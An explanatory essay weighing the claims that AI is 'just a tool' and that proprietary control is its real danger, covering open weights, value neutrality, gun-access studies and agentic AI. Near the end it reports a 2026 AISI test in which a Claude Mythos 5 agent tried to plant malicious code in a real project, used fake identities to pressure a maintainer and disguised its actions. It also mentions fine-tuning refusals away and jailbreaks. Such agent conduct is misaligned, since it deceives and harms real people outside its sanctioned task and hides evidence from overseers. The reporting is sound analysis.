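# "AI is just a tool" and "the real problem is proprietary control": two contested claims about AI risk

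## What do the two claims say, and who makes them?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) consists mostly of large models, which are programs that companies train on huge collections of text, images and other data. These models can write text and software, draw, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. People worry that criminals may use them to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, that the models may act in ways nobody intended, and that a handful of firms or governments may gain too much power through them. Two claims often come up in reply. One is that AI is just a tool, so any harm is the fault of the people who use it. The other is that the real danger lies in a few companies keeping AI to themselves. Many people hold both claims, although they are harder to reconcile than they seem.

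### Weights, safeguards and uplift

A trained model is a file of numbers. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the program's output better fits the training data. The final numbers are the model's weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, describes the file as "a vast pile of numbers that somehow produces intelligence" (Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*).

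The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send requests to the model through an app or a paid service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by early August, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. Some of these models need a data centre, but Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, can run on a personal computer, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Siegel thinks this is too generous, because the companies release the code that runs the model and hold back the code and data used to build it.

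Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights a little. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told a United Nations audience in 2026 that anybody can fine-tune an open model "for their own purpose", in a speech that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He meant that this would lead to more variety, but it also lets people fine-tune a model for purposes that its developer would have refused to serve.

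Some safeguards against misuse are in a model's weights, and others are run by its developer. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and the weights store the results of that training. Developers also filter questions and answers, have staff monitor usage, and can ban accounts. Somebody who downloads open weights avoids the filters, monitoring and bans, and can try to fine-tune the refusals away. This is why Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. As a writer for The Next Web puts it, a company can withdraw a product but cannot un-publish a file that thousands of people already have. Closed models are vulnerable too. Siegel points out that thieves can take the weights and that users "jailbreak" the models, which means tricking them into answering requests they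 would normally refuse.

How much any of this matters depends on uplift, which is the amount by which a model improves a person's chance of success over what it would be without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with textbooks and a search engine has a 2 per cent chance of finishing some harmful project, and that the same novice with a model has a 5 per cent chance. The uplift is 3 percentage points. A model may contain a lot of information about a dangerous subject and still give little uplift, because a library is just as useful or because the hard part is manual skill. Siegel makes a similar comparison when he argues that the question to ask about open models is whether they add meaningful risk to what is already available. Specialists call that added risk the marginal risk of a release.

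### The tool claim

Written out as an argument, the claim that AI is just a tool runs as follows.

1. No technology is good or bad in itself; only its uses are.
2. AI is a technology, and it does nothing until somebody uses it.
3. So when AI does harm, its users are responsible.
4. When users are responsible for a harm, the remedy is to deter and punish users and to leave the technology alone.
5. So AI itself is no danger, and nobody has good reason to restrict it.

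Hardly anyone spells out step 4. Most speakers just call AI a "tool", which can mean that AI is morally neutral, that the harm depends on the user, or that AI does nothing by itself. A person can accept any one of these statements and reject the others.

Philosophers call the general form of the first claim the value-neutrality thesis. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) states it in a strong form: "Necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values." The popular version is a remark by the linguist Noam Chomsky, from a January 2012 talk about education, not AI. "The hammer doesn't care whether you use it to build a house", he said, or whether a torturer uses it on somebody's skull. The Marginalian quotes the talk in *Noam Chomsky on the Purpose of Education* (2012). Chomsky later applied the hammer example to automation in a conversation with José Mujica, the former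 president of Uruguay, which appears in Lit Hub's *Noam Chomsky and José Mujica on the Double Edged Sword of Automation*. Before that conversation, the mathematician Hannah Fry had made the same point about software. In a 2018 passage quoted by Heyndels, she wrote that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Her example was GPS, which began as an aid to launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller) notes that philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis.

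The claim that harm depends on the user is about causes and blame, and it requires no view about neutrality. Elon Musk made this argument in January 2026, after users of his social network X had flooded it with sexualised images of real people, including children, that they had made with Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. In a post quoted by Claims Journal (2026), he wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" but does so "only according to user requests". Futurism reported that he had warned days earlier that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also shared posts that likened Grok to image editors such as Photoshop, according to Conger (2026), in *California investigates Elon Musk’s xAI over sexualized images*. Conger quotes the reply of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had just opened an investigation: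 "This isn't a bug in the system, this is a design in the system."

Musk also wrote that Grok will refuse requests for anything illegal, which is hard to reconcile with the first half of his defence. xAI decides whether to build in refusals, so Musk had already granted that the company's choices help determine which images Grok produces. The harm required both a user and a model that complied, so removing either would have prevented it. Step 4 of the argument leaves this out.

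The statement that AI does nothing by itself has more scholarly support. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends it against the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can examine its own conduct, and that present machines can do none of these things. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue similarly that large models, like writing, print and Internet search, are a way for people to draw on what others have found out. Margaryan still warns that people may become dependent on AI tools and on the logic built into them, and lose some autonomy and privacy as a result. She also writes that AI *should* remain under human control, which is a goal that people can fail to reach.

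Pope Leo XIV calls AI a tool but does not consider technology neutral. He has described AI as "above all else a tool", which Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, reads as a protest against exaggerated talk of machines that rival human minds. Yet in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) holds that "technology is never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Reilly also identifies a reassuring use of the word "tool" in the roboticist Rodney Brooks's description of AI as "a tool, not a threat", and objects that Brooks gives no justification for the contrast. The objection is logically sound, since a tool can also be a threat, as a loaded gun is in some hands.

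### The ownership claim

The claim about companies also has a definite structure.

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. People with great power and no rivals tend to abuse it.
3. A few companies control the most capable models, because they keep the weights to themselves.
4. The other dangers of AI are slight, or at least smaller than this one.
5. So the real danger is closed control, and the remedy is to spread the models widely.

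The argument depends on how strongly a speaker states premise 4. In the strong form, the other dangers hardly exist and closed control is the only real problem. That form has few careful defenders. Mujica comes nearest: he told Chomsky that AI is not in itself a problem, and that the problem is "who manages these technologies and what use they are put to". But he was talking about ownership in general. He worried about people who own no robots in an economy where robots do the work, and his remedy was redistribution, which publishing a model's weights would not achieve. Campaigners for open models usually concede more about the other dangers. The signatories of the July letter accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Siegel allows that publishing a model differs from publishing a research paper, since the paper only describes the capability that the software provides.

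A weaker form of the claim is that concentration is the greatest of several dangers. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. According to CFA Institute, LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, similarly told a British parliamentary group that the biggest risk he sees is a small number of companies capturing the flow of information.

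Others say only that the danger gets too little attention. A writer for the policy institute Chatham House calls concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI that policy debates often ignore, and gives the example of a list of AI risks from the company DeepMind that mentions it only indirectly. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that universities whose research made modern AI possible can barely get access to the best systems. His title calls concentration "a risk" rather than "the risk". The claim of neglect is by far the easiest to defend, because a writer can support it just by looking at what policymakers discuss, while Zuckerberg's ranking requires an estimate of how bad each danger is, including dangers that have not yet happened. But neglect alone doesn't justify publishing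 weights, and a person can believe the danger is neglected while favouring strict safeguards on every model.

### Where the claims help and hinder each other

Chomsky and Mujica combine the two claims in their conversation. Chomsky blames people rather than the machine, and Mujica identifies which people. The tool claim also supports the case for openness more directly. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher observes that the value-neutrality thesis seems to absolve engineers of responsibility and to recommend a general policy of free and open innovation. If models are harmless in themselves, a company has no safety reason to withhold its weights, and its talk of safety begins to look like a cover for commercial interest. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of this in 2023, as The Decoder reported in *Meta-AI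 chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

Premise 1 of the ownership claim creates a problem, because a monopoly is dangerous only if the thing monopolised matters, and a more dangerous AI monopoly requires more powerful AI. Jeremy Howard, arguing for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), warns that the groups in control of the strongest systems "could become more powerful than any state". In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within a few years and hopes it will be "a tool that empowers everyone". These two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a very powerful thing could still be morally neutral, but it could not be *just* a tool in the sense that lets a listener stop worrying.

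A writer for Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power and had dropped the question of whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg argues against his rivals that it is "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" is safe (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). This is an argument against concentrating power as a remedy, and it doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

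LeCun has a better answer, because his fear of monopoly does not depend on AI being brilliant. He thinks language models are "not very smart" and that people overstate the dangers of misuse. But he expects nearly all information to reach people through AI assistants, and a monopoly over those assistants would be dangerous in the way a monopoly over newspapers would be. So he can fear concentration and still play down cyberattacks and weapons. His position is weaker on cyberattacks, because they draw on coding skill, and he grants that the models are smart at coding and mathematics.

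His answer also requires him to give up the neutrality thesis. He told the same United Nations audience that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system", which is why he wants many systems from many makers. Siegel similarly objects to firms that quietly shape how a model reaches its answers. Both assume that an owner's values can end up inside the model, which the neutrality thesis denies.

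The two claims also conflict over users. If the harm a tool does depends on who uses it, that is a reason for access control, meaning any rule or barrier that limits who may use a model and for what. To argue from "harm depends on users" to "give it to everyone", a speaker must also claim that well-meaning users will hold the others in check. Zuckerberg does claim this, writing that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". Amodei doubts that this holds in biology, where he fears that a capable model could help an attacker weaponise a virus quickly, while defenders would need years to respond.

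## Are technologies morally neutral, and would that make them safe?

The argument that AI is just a tool begins from the value-neutrality thesis, which most people who repeat it treat as too obvious to need a defence. The philosopher Joseph Pitt did defend it, in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reduces Pitt's reasoning to two premises and a conclusion, and Heyndels works from nearly the same version:

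1. If an artifact contains moral values, people can identify those values empirically, by investigating the artifact.
2. Nobody can identify moral values in an artifact that way.
3. So artifacts contain no moral values.

An artifact here is any object that people make to do a job, such as a hammer or a bridge.

### Values in bridges and benches

Pitt says that readers who look at an actual road or bridge will find bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks where the values are and "How much do they weigh?" He also points out that people see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a mark of prestige while a player sees a step towards a professional career, and examining the stadium would not settle whose value it contains. Both points rest on his view that a value is somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act.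 A stadium cannot endorse anything, so on his view it has no values.

The best-known counterexample comes from a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. The planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses to pass under. According to Winner, Moses did this on purpose, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. If so, the racism seems to be in the bridges themselves, since they stop every bus regardless of what its driver thinks. Pitt replies that the blueprint would show both the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call the first number a value and the second mere engineering.

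The history is also in dispute. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Bernward Joerges and others have challenged that evidence. Miller uses the example anyway, assuming for the sake of argument that the story is true. Heyndels gives a better reason why the dispute doesn't matter. The strong form of the thesis is that artifacts *cannot* contain values, so a merely possible racist bridge would refute it as well as a real one.

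Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. The first is that values in artifacts must be identifiable. Miller objects that a thing can exist without anybody noticing it, and that values in technology often work because people overlook them. For example, high bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by see only a bench. The second premise is that nobody can find values in artifacts, and Miller gives examples of people finding them. The designers of a computer game that teaches girls to program wrote autonomy and gender equity into their design documents as guiding values. When there are no documents, an investigator can ask what could explain an odd feature, which is how Winner came to study the bridges.

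Miller derives a test from this. An artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to do so effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The last condition makes the verdict depend on the particular bench, since bars that help elderly people stand up would have another justification.

Heyndels agrees with Miller that the neutrality thesis is false but thinks these objections fail. Somebody who investigates properly can still identify a value that most people overlook. For example, a programmer could tell from the code of X whether the site boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program never could. To refute the first premise, Miller would need a value that nobody could identify, and he offers none. Design documents and warning signs don't refute the second premise either, because Pitt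 can answer that their meaning depends on the people who read them, not on the paper and metal.

Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong to treat an artifact as only a physical object. Physics can describe the mass and shape of a car battery, but it cannot describe the battery as faulty, because a thing is faulty only in relation to what it is for. A full description of an artifact therefore includes its function, and researchers often discover functions. Biologists worked out what hearts do, and when historians argue over Caro's evidence about what Moses wanted from his bridges, they are having an empirical dispute about an artifact's purpose. If investigators find that someone built an object for a cruel or decent purpose, and that people mostly use it for that purpose, Heyndels thinks they have identified a moral value in it.

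On his account, an artifact's value can also change. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others have used it that way, and that use helps explain why dynamite still exists. Heyndels also counts some harms that nobody intended. For example, an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but failed to track a Black man's, and he thinks such a product goes against the value of fairness whatever its designers intended.

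Pitt could best resist this argument at the step from functions to values. He could accept that historians can discover what Moses intended, but insist that this is a fact about Moses rather than the bridge. Heyndels would answer that a bridge is by definition something people build for a purpose, so a fact about its purpose is a fact about the bridge. That seems right for objects with one overriding purpose, such as a gas chamber, but it is less clear for a general-purpose product whose makers and users want many different things from it. Heyndels also traces the values in artifacts back to what people intended or carelessly ignored, so the two philosophers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

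Pitt's fallback position is that it is trivial to say a technology contains values, because every human decision involves values in the same sense. Engineers who choose between a cheap way of casting a ceiling and a safer one, for example, weigh money against safety, and one could say that the finished ceiling contains their choice. Miller answers that objects outlast the decisions behind them. New York's subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its designers could have made it accessible to disabled people. Attitudes to disability can change quickly, but Miller judges that making the subway accessible now is practically impossible, because engineers would have to dig up much of it again.

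### How decent users can do harm together

In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, Morrow (2013) asks whether bad results always trace back to bad or ignorant users, leaving aside whether values are in objects. He defines the neutrality thesis as the claim that a new technology can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences that affect how they use it, or if decent users act out of ignorance. Likewise, good consequences require decent preferences, or vicious users who act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation just for having it, such as a wish to see an innocent person hurt. Every other preference is "minimally decent". Morrow deliberately makes this category broad enough to include ordinary impatience and an unwillingness to keep making large sacrifices for others.

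He then makes the case for the thesis as strongly as its supporters could. An invention affects the world only when somebody uses it, or when others react to the prospect of its use. If using it does more harm than good, the user either knew this or did not. If the user knew, a vicious preference is to blame, and if not, ignorance is. Those are the only possibilities, so none of the blame falls on the technology.

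To test this, Morrow borrows a model from economics in which an invention lowers the cost of doing something, where cost includes money, time, effort and discomfort. The Internet, for example, made it less uncomfortable to say hurtful things to strangers. When the cost of an action falls relative to the alternatives, people do it more often, even though what they want hasn't changed. Morrow's example is Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values a Broadway show at 10 points and a local play at 5, and that each hour of travel subtracts 1 point. The six-hour round trip leaves Broadway worth 10 − 6 = 4 points, so she sees the local play. If a new train cuts the journey to one hour each way, Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points, and she goes there instead, although her tastes are the same.

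His main argument applies the same model to people who share a resource. Suppose ten crews fish a bay, and the fish can replace up to 100 tonnes a year. With hand nets, each crew can land at most 10 tonnes a year, so together they cannot overfish the bay. Then someone invents a trawl that lets a crew land 20 tonnes for the same work. Each tonne caught above 100 reduces the bay's catch over the following years by 2 tonnes, and the ten crews share that loss equally.

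A crew that raises its catch from 10 tonnes to 20 gains 10 tonnes now. The extra catch leaves the bay with 20 tonnes less fish later, but the crew bears only a tenth of that loss, 2 tonnes, so it gains 8 tonnes overall whatever the others do. If all ten crews do the same, each gains 10 tonnes now and loses 20 later.

| Crews landing 20 tonnes | Gain or loss for each of those crews | Gain or loss for each crew that stays at 10 |
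|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +8 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

Once every crew is overfishing, all ten are worse off than with hand nets, and any crew that stops alone falls from −10 to −18. The crews all know this, since they can read the table, and none of them wants to hurt anyone. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Morrow finds others in suburban sprawl, cheap fossil fuel and nuclear arsenals.

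A defender of neutrality can reply that the crews are selfish and that selfishness is a vice. Morrow answers, first, that there are limits to what people can be morally required to do, and most moral theories allow them to give some preference to their own families and projects. Second, even if such preferences deserve condemnation, nearly everybody has them, so a technology that would be harmless if people were saints still does harm. He compares the defender to someone who blames people's susceptibility to a toxic insecticide rather than the insecticide.

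The first answer is stronger for some crews than for others. When the first crew overfishes, it gains 8 tonnes and its neighbours lose 18 tonnes between them, which looks selfish. But the last crew loses 18 tonnes by holding out, while the nine crews that caused the loss are down only 8 each, and it is hard to condemn the last crew for giving in. So the thesis fails at least for latecomers, who are most of the people in a real fishery.

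Morrow's other kind of case involves a single user. People tend to undervalue benefits that come later. Television made a quiet evening at home far more entertaining, so it drew people away from learning an instrument or going to community meetings, which are less enjoyable at the time but more rewarding over the years. This kind of impatience is a weakness, but people hardly deserve condemnation for it.

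### From "neutral" to "safe"

Even if Morrow is wrong and Pitt is right, it would not follow that AI is no danger. The value-neutrality thesis in its usual forms is about where values are and who deserves blame, and neither determines how much harm occurs. Morrow remarks that even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral on his formulation of the thesis, since their effects depended on the vicious preferences of the people who built and ran them. Being neutral in that sense would not make a technology safe. Some defenders of the thesis acknowledge this. *All Technology is Value-neutral* argues that only persons hold values and then adds that "not all technology is beneficial".

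A technology that isn't morally neutral can also make people safer. Dutch sea dikes are a standard example of an artifact with a moral value built in, because their whole function is to keep people safe. Nor does neutrality guarantee safety, since a vial of poison could be neutral in Pitt's sense and still kill whoever drinks it.

Morrow's model shows how a neutral tool can increase harm. A man who resents a former colleague might be willing to spend an hour humiliating her, but not a week. Making a convincing fake photograph would once have taken him a week of learning to use an image editor, so he never did it. Then a new program lets him make one in a minute, and he does. His preferences are as vicious as before, and he alone chose to act on them. Pitt could inspect the program and find no values in it. But even though the man is to blame, the program contributed to the harm, because the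 fake photograph would not exist without it.

People sometimes use "neutral" to mean instead that a technology's good and bad uses balance out. Heyndels mentions a similar, weak version of the thesis, in which artifacts contain values that conflict and cancel out, but he doubts that anyone could calculate this. This kind of neutrality offers little security. On OEB Insights, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares neutrality to a ball at rest, which may have no force acting on it or two equal forces pushing it in opposite directions. In the second case, the ball starts to roll as soon as one force grows. Similarly, if AI's benefits and harms balanced today, a change that made one harmful use easier could upset the balance tomorrow. Balance would at least be relevant to safety, but a speaker who relies on it has to measure the good and bad effects, which can't be done through philosophical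 argument about artifacts.

### What access to guns does to suicide rates

Pitt uses guns as an example, and researchers have measured what happens when access to them changes. Suicide is a useful test of the idea that outcomes depend on people's intentions. If outcomes depended only on intentions, people who wanted to die would do so with or without a gun, and access to guns would affect the method but not the number of deaths.

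The largest study, *Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (Studdert and colleagues, 2020), linked voter rolls to state records of gun transfers and deaths to follow 26.3 million adults for up to twelve years, none of whom had a previous record of acquiring a handgun. About 676,000 of them then acquired one. After adjusting for age, ethnic group, neighbourhood and ownership of rifles and shotguns, the study found that men with handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men without them. For women, the figure was 7.2 times. Before adjustment, the suicide rate was about 48 a year per 100,000 handgun owners and 9 per 100,000 non-owners.

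Firearm suicides accounted for all of this difference. Women who owned handguns died by suicide using other methods about as often as other women did. Male owners did so less often than other men, which suggests that some of them would have used another method if they had not owned a gun. But before adjustment, male owners had 38 more firearm suicides a year per 100,000 than other men, and only 3 fewer suicides by other methods.

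People who buy guns may differ from people who don't, and some buy one because they already intend to die. The timing of the deaths partly supports this. From the day buyers could collect the gun to the thirtieth day after purchase, their rate of firearm suicide was about 100 times that of non-owners. Yet 52 per cent of the firearm suicides among owners came more than a year after purchase, and a plan to die explains those purchases much less well. The researchers also compared deaths from diseases linked to drinking, smoking and injecting drugs. Owners did not die more often of alcoholic liver disease or, from the age of 50, of lung cancer. They did die more often of endocarditis, a heart infection that is more common among people who inject drugs, so the groups were not perfectly alike.

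A rule change in the Israeli army comes closer to holding intentions fixed, because the soldiers did not choose it. The army drafts people aged 18 to 21, and about 90 per cent of its suicides in 2003–2005 involved firearms, according to the summary in Harvard School of Public Health's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*. In 2006 it began requiring soldiers to leave their weapons on base when they went home for weekends. Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues, in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy*, found that the suicide rate then fell by 40 per cent. Most of the fall was in firearm suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. A general improvement in soldiers' mental health should have reduced weekday suicides too.

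The weapons rule was one part of a wider prevention programme, though. The army also trained commanders to recognise warning signs, placed mental health officers in service units and tried to remove the stigma of seeking help. Shelef and Tatsa-Laur, in *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces*, report a 57 per cent fall after the whole programme and credit both reduced access to weapons and greater willingness to seek help. Still, the fall was concentrated at weekends, which suggests that the weapons rule explains a large part of it.

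In both places guns were as neutral, in Pitt's sense, as they ever are, yet their availability mattered a great deal. It is less certain how far this applies to people who want to harm others. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* examines what happened after Missouri stopped requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 2007. Firearm suicides among young adults were 21.8 per cent higher and suicides by other methods were 8.1 per cent lower, which again suggests that some people switch methods. Earlier studies had linked the same repeal to more firearm homicides. But firearm suicides were lower after the state changed its law on concealed weapons in 2011, and the researchers suspect that other factors played a part, so comparisons of this kind are easily confounded.

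Suicide also differs from most crime. Studdert and colleagues note that attempts are often impulsive and that most people who survive one do not later die by suicide, so a barrier that lasts a single weekend can save a life. A person who spends months planning an attack has time to get round such a barrier. The evidence from guns therefore applies most directly to impulsive harms, such as making an abusive image in anger, and less well to harms that take long preparation.

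### What defenders of neutrality can still hold

None of this reduces the guilt of a person who shoots somebody. Pitt feared that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own choices, and his critics have largely accepted the point. Heyndels holds that we should assign responsibility to human beings. An essay from Santa Clara University accepts the slogan that people do the killing, and adds only that having a gun can gradually incline a person to act in certain ways.

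But one person's blame does not reduce another's. The man who makes the fake photograph is fully to blame for it, and a company that built its program to make such pictures on request can be to blame as well. The argument that AI is just a tool requires that only users be responsible, and Pitt's own view does not support that. Pitt (2004), in *Ethical Colonialism*, attributes whatever is normative about artifacts to the decisions of the people who design, manufacture and use them. So a follower of Pitt can judge xAI's decisions about what Grok would refuse just as severely as its users' requests.

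Miller gives examples of people who excused themselves with the neutrality thesis. Arms dealers say they only provide neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as an architect who dealt with technical matters and left politics to others. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to work that seemed morally neutral to them. Floridi makes a related complaint about chatbots in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024). He calls it irresponsible to test a technology on the public to see what happens, and sees this as a failed attempt to shift responsibility from designers to users, small print included.

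Morrow concedes to defenders that even if technologies are not neutral, it doesn't follow that society should control research or punish inventors. Nobody can predict the effects of most inventions far ahead, and engineers who expected punishment for misuse they could not foresee might stop inventing. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology, or to give it to everybody, therefore needs evidence about that particular technology.

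### Values in AI models

Several writers have applied Winner's argument to AI. Nizan Geslevich Packin does so in a Forbes article, summarised in the University of Haifa's *New Article* (2025), using disputed output from Google's Gemini and antisemitic output from Grok as examples. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, starts from George Orwell's remark that tanks lend themselves to despotism because they are expensive and hard to make, while rifles are inherently democratic. Stanley thought ChatGPT looked a lot like a tank when it appeared in 2022. A follower of Pitt could accept Orwell's remark, because it concerns the price of weapons and who can afford them.

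Miller's test gives a clearer result for trained refusals. Refusing to help someone build a weapon is a value-laden function, and the developer's only reason for setting the relevant weights as they are is to produce that refusal. By this test, the weights embody a value, though fine-tuning may remove it.

Pitt meant his question about where the values are to be rhetorical, but researchers have also looked for values inside models. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) presents a method for finding the individual units of a network that relate to particular values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that language models have an intrinsic value system that researchers can measure and adjust. It offers its method as a way to keep models "transparent and controllable tools", so it evidently treats having values as compatible with being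 a tool.

Pitt's complaint that talk of values in technology is vague still has some force. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), by researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, examines 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reports that the field often does not define those values, which makes measurements of them hard to interpret.

AI may also weaken Morrow's simplifying assumption that an invention changes how easy actions are but not what people prefer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns. If that holds up, a chatbot can change both how easy an action is and how much the user wants to do it, which makes it harder to treat the user's intentions as formed before they use the tool.

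The most direct reply to Pitt uses his own definition of a value. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that for Pitt a value ranks possible states of affairs and moves somebody to act. A bridge does neither, but an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by choosing among actions) ranks its options and acts on the ranking. They also say that a system must contain some model of what is morally better or worse to embody moral values. A cash machine that shows the correct balance doesn't qualify, because it merely follows instructions and has no representation of honesty.

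Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which other researchers labelled the available actions for killing, lying, stealing and other wrongs. One agent learned to play by collecting rewards. The researchers then gave a version of it an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored how immoral each possible action was and made bad actions less attractive to the agent. This version behaved better on ten of thirteen measures and worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also instructed another agent, which ran on the language model GPT-4, to be kind, honest and harmless. It did better on every measure except deception, where it was marginally worse.

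The second result is weaker evidence against Pitt than the first. He could say that a person wrote the values into the instructions, and that another person could have written the opposite. The artificial conscience is harder to explain away, because it continues to rank actions that its designers never considered. It still learned from people's judgements of right and wrong, as Heyndels would expect. But unlike a bridge, whose fixed height affects every bus in the same way, this agent chooses among options as they come up. Danaher observes in his IEET article that the neutrality thesis is most plausible when the only relationship to consider is between a user and a tool, and an agent that makes its own choices complicates that relationship.

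## Is an AI system that acts on its own still a tool?

A tool in the ordinary sense does one thing each time somebody uses it. A person types a sentence into a translation program, reads the French version and decides what to do with it. With an AI agent, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. If a user asks for a cheap trip to Lyon, an agent might compare trains with flights, open an account with a hotel that no person picked, and pay.

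The same model can serve as a chatbot or an agent. To turn a chatbot into an agent, a developer puts it inside a program that gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can request, such as searching the web, running code or filling in a form. The model requests an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A person may approve every step or none.

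This sense of the word "agent" is modest, because a machine could lack the forethought and intention that Margaryan requires of an agent and still take steps that no person chose. A thermostat also runs unattended, but its maker decided in advance what it would do at each temperature. The developers of an AI agent can't decide in advance what it will do in each situation, since people use agents to find steps that nobody has worked out.

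### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to get the benefits of very capable AI with less of the danger. Developers could build "tool AI", which would work out the best action for some purpose and show people the answer, its likely effects and the alternatives, without acting on it. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. An "agent AI" would make the same calculation and then take the action itself.

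The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users and markets would push tools to become agents. Having a person read and approve each recommendation is slow and expensive, so firms that let their software act on its own will tend to beat those that don't. Gwern also expected agents to be more capable, because a system that can choose which data to look at and which calculations to run will learn faster than one that waits for a person to choose.

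By 2026, events had mostly supported Gwern's argument. Programmers routinely hand whole tasks to agents that write, run and correct code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. Karnofsky was right that tool AI was possible and useful, and many people still use chatbots only to answer questions. But such a model remains a tool only until someone connects it to other systems, which is easy to do.

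### What Claude Mythos 5 did in a test

In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack computer systems. It placed each model, working as an agent, in a simulated network and told it to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download software. Staff had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do.

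In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly available software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its leftover accounts.

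The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The conduct had begun on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or instructed it not to. AISI had thought such a prohibition unnecessary because the models' training was supposed to make them behave. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. This explains only part of what happened, because AISI reports that the agent acted this way in some runs even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

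### Did the model mistake a real person for a simulated one?

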